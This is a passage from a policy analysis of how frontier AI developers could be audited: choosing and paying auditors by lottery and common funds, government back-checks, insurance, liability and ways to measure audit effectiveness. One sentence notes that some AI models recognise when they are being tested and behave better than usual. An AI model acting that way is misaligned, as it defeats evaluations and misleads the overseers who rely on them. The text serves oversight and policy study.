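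Cihon and colleagues recommend this emphasis. Because technical criteria go out of date, they want certification to stress things of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. Their advice would keep a certificate valid for longer. But training and governance are also what a company can most easily document without making its models safer, so a scheme that stressed them without updating its technical criteria would make the prediction more likely to come true.

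### What a pass reveals about rare disasters

A pass is stronger evidence of safety when auditors detect a larger share of serious flaws. Suppose that one developer in ten has a hidden flaw that could cause a disaster, and that auditors detect 30% of such flaws and never fail a developer without one. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 would have a flaw. Auditors would catch 30 of them and pass the other 970 developers, including 70 with a flaw. A developer that passed would therefore have about a 7% chance of having a hidden flaw, compared with 10% before the audit. If auditors detected 90% of the flaws, that chance would fall to about 1%.

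Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for AI audits, and it will take a long time to learn from experience. If each of five developers had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, there would still be a 74% chance of three years without one. At the same rate, the 5,000 workplaces certified under SA8000 would have about 100 disasters a year, and investigators could compare each one with the audit before it. Near misses, such as a stolen model or a bypassed safeguard, are a more practical test of AI audits, as long as developers report them.

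Some models can recognize when they are being tested and behave better than usual, much like factory workers whose managers have coached them for an audit.

A passed audit also covers only what the auditor was required to examine. Faveri and Auld note that this limit protected an auditor at Rana Plaza from legal liability for missing the danger. According to Brundage and colleagues, the frontier AI laws in California and New York don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI, so a developer could comply fully and still cause them.

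### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more optimistic about voluntary standards. They argue that standards written jointly by companies, academics and campaigners, though not ideal, would govern AI better than regulators could. Governments can't easily compete with salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, and they react slowly. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have one purpose, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

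Mueller and Yoo give several reasons to expect companies to adopt demanding standards:

- Companies fear that the government will step in if voluntary efforts look weak. A study by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) found evidence that this threat works.
- Companies can already face lawsuits over harm from careless use of AI, and following a recognized standard can help them show that they took reasonable care.
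- A company that chose a weak industry standard over a stricter one with broad public support would risk a backlash.
- Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers have competing interests, so no single group can easily control the standard. Regulators are open to industry influence too.

The threat of regulation and lawsuits could partly make up for the missing price premium, making AI companies more likely to join a certification program and less likely to leave. The threat of new laws is more credible now that Illinois has passed one. The forest labels partly support the argument about backlash. Industry-backed labels raised their standards when critics compared them with FSC's, but the gap between SFI and FSC still widened.

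The main weakness of the argument is that its success stories come from computing. One is Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it had greater range and speed. Laptop makers follow the Wi-Fi standard because customers would return a laptop that couldn't connect, so the standard needs little outside enforcement. But an AI developer that skips a safety test reaches the market sooner with a product that works just as well. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some AI standards will bring companies costs and no immediate benefit. Forest and labor certification are a better guide to how those standards will fare than Wi-Fi is.

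Mueller and Yoo propose that the government punish companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. That could deter false claims, but only if somebody discovers them, so the proposal still depends on auditors or whistleblowers willing to report what they find.

Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s, an international body designed a set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection before engineers knew what would work. Many governments backed it, but it was too complicated and lost to the internet's protocols, whose designers insisted on seeing working versions first. They say premature AI standards could provide "only the illusion of safety or security". This is a good argument against fixing technical tests in law today. Waiting also means auditors may have little besides paperwork to check for some time.

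### Developers abroad and open weights

Private standards can cross borders more easily than laws, which Mueller and Yoo count among the main advantages of such standards. FSC could also certify across borders, but it certified almost no forest in the poorest countries, where buyers may not have asked for certificates. AI developers abroad may likewise face little demand for certification if their customers care mainly about price and performance.

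Unlike in forestry, the developers left at the bottom can be technically strong. Mueller and Yoo cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reportedly matched advanced Western models despite being trained with much less computing power. A developer can therefore build a highly capable model and stay below the computing threshold in the Illinois law. If it gives the model away, it may also stay below the law's revenue threshold.

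Partial participation also achieves less in AI than in forestry. A well-managed forest is a benefit even if the forest next door is badly managed, but a catastrophe caused by one AI model could harm people everywhere, including the customers of careful developers. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a fifth has a 6% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. Audits that halve the risk at the four careful developers would lower the total to about 8%, while halving the risk at the fifth developer alone would lower it to about 7%.

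Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone can then use to run the model. A certifier that finds a serious fault in such a model can withdraw the certificate, but nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. Brundage and colleagues focus their proposals mainly on models with unpublished weights because many of the problems are different when weights are published.

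Open weights do solve one problem common to the other cases. Evaluators can test an open model without the developer's permission, so the developer can't choose who examines it, limit their time or redact their findings. But evaluators still can't see how the developer made its decisions, and they usually get the model only after its release, when a warning comes too late to stop the model from spreading.

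## Ways to choose, pay and check AI auditors

Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own auditors. Researchers and campaigners have proposed ways to remove that choice or weaken its effect. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from other industries, particularly in Gujarat, where assigning auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work together eliminated most false reports of compliance. Nobody has tried this combination on AI developers.

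### Five developers and three auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Paying the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out. Combining the plan with a compulsory audit, like the one in Illinois, would prevent that.

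Suppose five developers each need one audit a year, each audit costs $1 million, and only three firms are qualified (these numbers are invented). If the developers choose their auditors and the work is spread as evenly as possible, two firms have two clients each and the third has one. Each client then supplies half the income of the first two firms or all the income of the third. A firm that wrote a harsh report could lose that income if the client moved to a competitor.

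Now suppose that a public body draws lots every year, giving two firms two audits each and the third firm one, and pays them from a common fund. One developer still accounts for half or all of a firm's work in any given year. But each firm can expect an average of $1.67 million a year whatever it reported the year before, so a harsh report doesn't reduce its expected income. The body has to repeat the lottery every year because if developers could renew their first auditor's contract, firms would again have an incentive to report leniently.

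### Scarce expertise and trade secrets

An auditor assigned by lottery may know less about a developer's systems than one the developer would have chosen. Suppose the chosen auditor finds 80% of serious flaws but reports only half of what it finds, while the assigned auditor reports everything it finds. The chosen auditor then reports 40% of serious flaws, so the lottery would lead to fewer reported flaws if the assigned auditor finds less than 40%.

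Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialize. Apollo focuses on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A body that chose auditors by lot only from specialists might find just one qualified candidate. It could instead choose the lead auditor by lot and let that firm hire specialists. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting to fill gaps in expertise. The *Position Statement* from interface recommends that the EU and its member states use grants and competitions to increase the supply of assessors.

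A lottery also exposes more trade secrets. In the example, each auditor would have worked inside about four of the five developers after five years. Developers will worry about leaks to competitors, particularly if a competitor influences the auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points out that these conditions require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

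Auditors could limit the risk by letting only a few team members read the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises. The public body could also let a developer reject an assigned auditor because of a specific conflict of interest. It would have to judge each objection itself, or developers could use objections to get rid of strict auditors.

### Paying from a common fund

Donations and payments from developers currently fund AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources, including insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. They recommend more research rather than any one funding model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

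A levy could be as small as 0.01% of revenue. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, that would raise $10 million, enough for ten audits at $1 million each. But a developer that supplied most of the money could press the fund to cut fees or drop a strict auditor. A compulsory levy set by a formula would make this harder. The fund would also have to pay enough for a thorough audit, which plants in Gujarat often failed to do.

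Donations don't guarantee independence either. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators depend on charities linked to effective altruism and have close ties to the AI industry. He also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Readers can't judge the risk from a stake they don't know about, though these objections don't show that any evaluator changed a finding to please a donor.

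### Government back-checks

A government institute could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. The UK AI Security Institute is the best equipped for this, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This new body would hold AI auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

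Gabriel Weil, a law professor, raises a difficult objection in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Governments want private auditors because they lack expertise, but they need much of the same expertise to catch a lenient auditor. A government that had this expertise would have less reason to use private auditors.

Sampling partly solves this problem. If there were 20 audits a year and an institute back-checked 20% of them, it would repeat only four. It would still need people as skilled as the auditors, but fewer of them. Back-checks would work better for tests of stored models than for judgments such as whether safety staff have enough authority.

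### Rotation, other business and job offers

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, states that an organization that evaluates a developer should not be owned or governed by that developer, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings. A firm that earns $1 million from an audit and $10 million from consulting for the same client has much more to lose than the audit fee.

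Regular rotation is meant to keep auditors from becoming too friendly with a client, but the evidence for it is modest. Factory auditors reported only slightly fewer violations on return visits, and a three-year limit did not prevent false readings in Gujarat. Rotation also loses knowledge that a new team may need months to rebuild. Changing the lead auditor while keeping some of the technical staff would reduce that loss.

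Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, who runs it and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many experts, because few people understand frontier AI and developers employ many of them. A rule could instead bar a person with a conflict from the relevant audit without disqualifying their whole organization.

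None of these rules removes an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model. A legal right to the necessary material, like the one auditors will have in Illinois, would help, but a developer that is allowed to switch auditors could still replace the evaluator.

### Publication, liability and whistleblowers

Publishing audit reports in full would let outside experts check an auditor's reasoning. Developers object that it would reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. Auditors also have reason to keep some methods private, because developers could train models to pass a published test. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest redacted reports for the public and full reports for the developer's board and, in some cases, regulators.

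*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay about New York's frontier AI law, argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep findings from regulators. Officials could then check whether a redaction hides a failure. Publishing findings isn't enough to make developers act, since the Belfer Center researchers found no specific public response to most of the significant problems that evaluators published.

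Auditors would have more reason to be careful if victims could sue them for negligence. RINA lost little after the Ali Enterprises fire, and the FRONTIER Act would shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. But auditors who could be sued might confirm only that a developer ran a test and avoid saying whether the test was any good. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, cites a commenter who thought that auditors facing liability should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions.

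An auditor also can't lose more in a lawsuit than it has. An audit firm with $5 million would lose all of it whether the claim was for $10 million or $1 billion. Lawmakers could cap damages at, for example, ten times the audit fee. A firm paid $1 million for an audit would then risk up to $10 million, and could insure part of that. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors some legal protection, but only if they followed established best practices.

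Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer hid from its auditor, or what an auditor left out. Protecting them from dismissal isn't enough, since SAI cleared RINA despite evidence from Kishore Sharfudeen, a former RINA auditor. An AI whistleblower would also need a way to report to an agency that neither the developer nor the auditor funds. Some whistleblowers will be mistaken or resentful, and some will hold dangerous information, so a confidential channel to investigators is safer than relying on the press.

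### A contract that outsiders can enforce

The Bangladesh Accord let unions take brands to binding arbitration, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is only a set of voluntary pledges. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company sells AI audits, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who audits the AI auditors.

An equivalent of the Bangladesh Accord would need a party with the power to enforce it and a reason to do so. Frontier AI has no obvious counterpart to the garment unions, and AI companies' customers have not threatened to leave together. Governments are large customers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI. But an agency that wants the newest model may be reluctant to enforce an audit requirement that delays its access.

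A more modest contract could protect evaluators. A developer could promise them several years of access and the right to publish, and let an arbitrator decide whether it had broken the promise. An evaluator could then criticize one model without depending on the developer's goodwill to see the next. The developer would have to agree to the contract, though, and most garment brands refused a binding one until Rana Plaza collapsed.

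### Insurers with money at stake

Weil proposes replacing IVOs with insurers. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety or hire specialists to do it. An insurer that charged a dangerous developer too little would have to pay for the resulting harm, while one that charged too much would lose the client. Insurers could also require developers to fix safety problems as a condition of coverage.

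Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers that founded it wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the products' buyers are usually the people at risk. Frontier AI, however, can harm people who never bought it. Weil also cites American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

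Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but wouldn't judge whether a model was safe. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing its weights, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more for systems they couldn't evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open with them.

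So far, some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says this is because insurers can't see whether the safeguards their clients claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify clients' security. Insurance may therefore depend on reliable audits as much as it improves them.

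Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees that insurers could make frontier developers safer, but only under a carefully designed law. If the law required about $100 million of coverage for a wide range of harms, insurers would compete on price and do little to prevent losses. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so no outsider's money would be at risk.

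Trout would require a few major developers to buy large amounts of coverage for catastrophes and forbid them to rely on such subsidiaries. He prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. American Nuclear Insurers is specialized, though not a mutual. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents. If five developers owned it equally, a $1 billion claim against one would cost each of them $200 million, so each would have a reason to watch the others. They would also share an interest in playing down risks that might alarm regulators.

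Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund his 2025 paper. The paper by Brundage and colleagues favors a closer look at payment by insurers, but Trout, Dattani and Weil contributed to it, so it isn't independent support for the idea.

An insurer can also save money by helping its client win lawsuits instead of preventing harm. Trout warns that a dominant insurer may even gain from keeping industry standards low if courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

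### Losses too large to insure or too rare to price

The incentive weakens when a disaster would cost more than the insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion at stake and a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year and the insurer $500,000. If checking the safeguard cost more than $500,000 a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

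The insurer won't learn the right price for covering such a rare event from experience either. If it wrongly put the chance at 1 in 10,000, it would still have a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. A competitor that charged the right price would lose customers during that time and might well go out of business.

Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, though according to Trout they offered no coverage for nuclear power plants until the government intervened. Trout finds that insurers price rare events fairly well once they have recognized the danger. But insurers, like governments, didn't foresee the September 11 attacks or the long closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused ruinous losses.

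Several proposals would raise more money for large losses:

- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry fund for recurring smaller losses and federal support for extreme ones.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.
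- An Oxford Law Blogs (2025) post supports making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, which would give each a stake in its rivals' safety.

These plans would compensate more victims, but they don't all improve the assessment. Bond investors can't lose more than they put in, and a federal guarantee moves the largest losses to taxpayers. Shared liability creates a stronger incentive, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt all the developers.

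Weil accepts that insurance alone can't handle the most extreme risks. He wants continued public oversight of them, and punitive damages when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as preventing the theft of models, reduce the extreme risks too. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where small incidents are common, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a model could help someone build one without causing any smaller losses first.

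### Standards set by government

Some groups think private bodies should not set the standards at all. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further than Congress (ARI, 2026). They argued that developers had repeatedly broken the public's trust and that, when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

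A government standard would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audits, which is that developers can write easy rules for themselves. However, officials may lack the expertise to write good rules, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Its clearinghouse is partly a response to this, since private auditors would do the technical work under federal supervision.

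Officials could first require adequate safeguards and define "adequate" in later regulations, as the essay on New York's law recommends. But government standards would not make auditors honest. Gujarat's pollution limits were law, and auditors still reported false readings.

Even an honest audit can achieve little if its standard is badly chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that badly designed systems could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

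### Recording practices before the first audit

Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so in 2027 researchers could record how long each developer tests a model, who can delay a release, how often the company breaks its own rules and how many near misses it has. Some developers may already have changed their practices because of the law, so an earlier start would be better. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. Developers may be more willing to provide honest records if the law keeps them confidential for a few years.

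Developers could also store copies of their models and safeguards. A researcher in 2029 could then run the same tests on the 2027 and 2029 versions. Researchers would still need a comparison group, which is hard to find among so few developers.

Suppose a lottery picks which two of five developers are audited first. There are ten possible pairs, so even if the two audited developers improved the most, there would be a 1 in 10 chance of that happening by luck. A lottery within each developer would provide more evidence. If each of the five had made 20 specific safety commitments, a lottery could pick ten of each developer's commitments for auditors to examine in the first year. A separate team would check all 100 a year later. If developers were keeping 85% of the examined commitments and 60% of the others, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

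Developers might achieve that result by moving staff away from unaudited commitments, which would exaggerate the benefit. They might instead improve on all their commitments because they expected more audits later, which would hide some of the benefit. The records from 2027 would help researchers detect both.

A second lottery could test who should choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. If each of these four risks had its own annual audit, five developers would have 20 audits a year. Ten of these could be picked at random for developers to choose the auditors, and a public body could assign auditors to the rest. If a common fund paid for all 20, the comparison would separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, which the Gujarat trial could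 not do.

A government institute would then repeat the main tests. If over three years it found missed problems in 15 of the 30 audits by chosen auditors and 6 of the 30 by assigned ones, that would be strong evidence for assigning auditors. Auditors should also give the institute a confidential list of every problem they found and what the developer did about it, so that researchers could count repairs that companies never announce.
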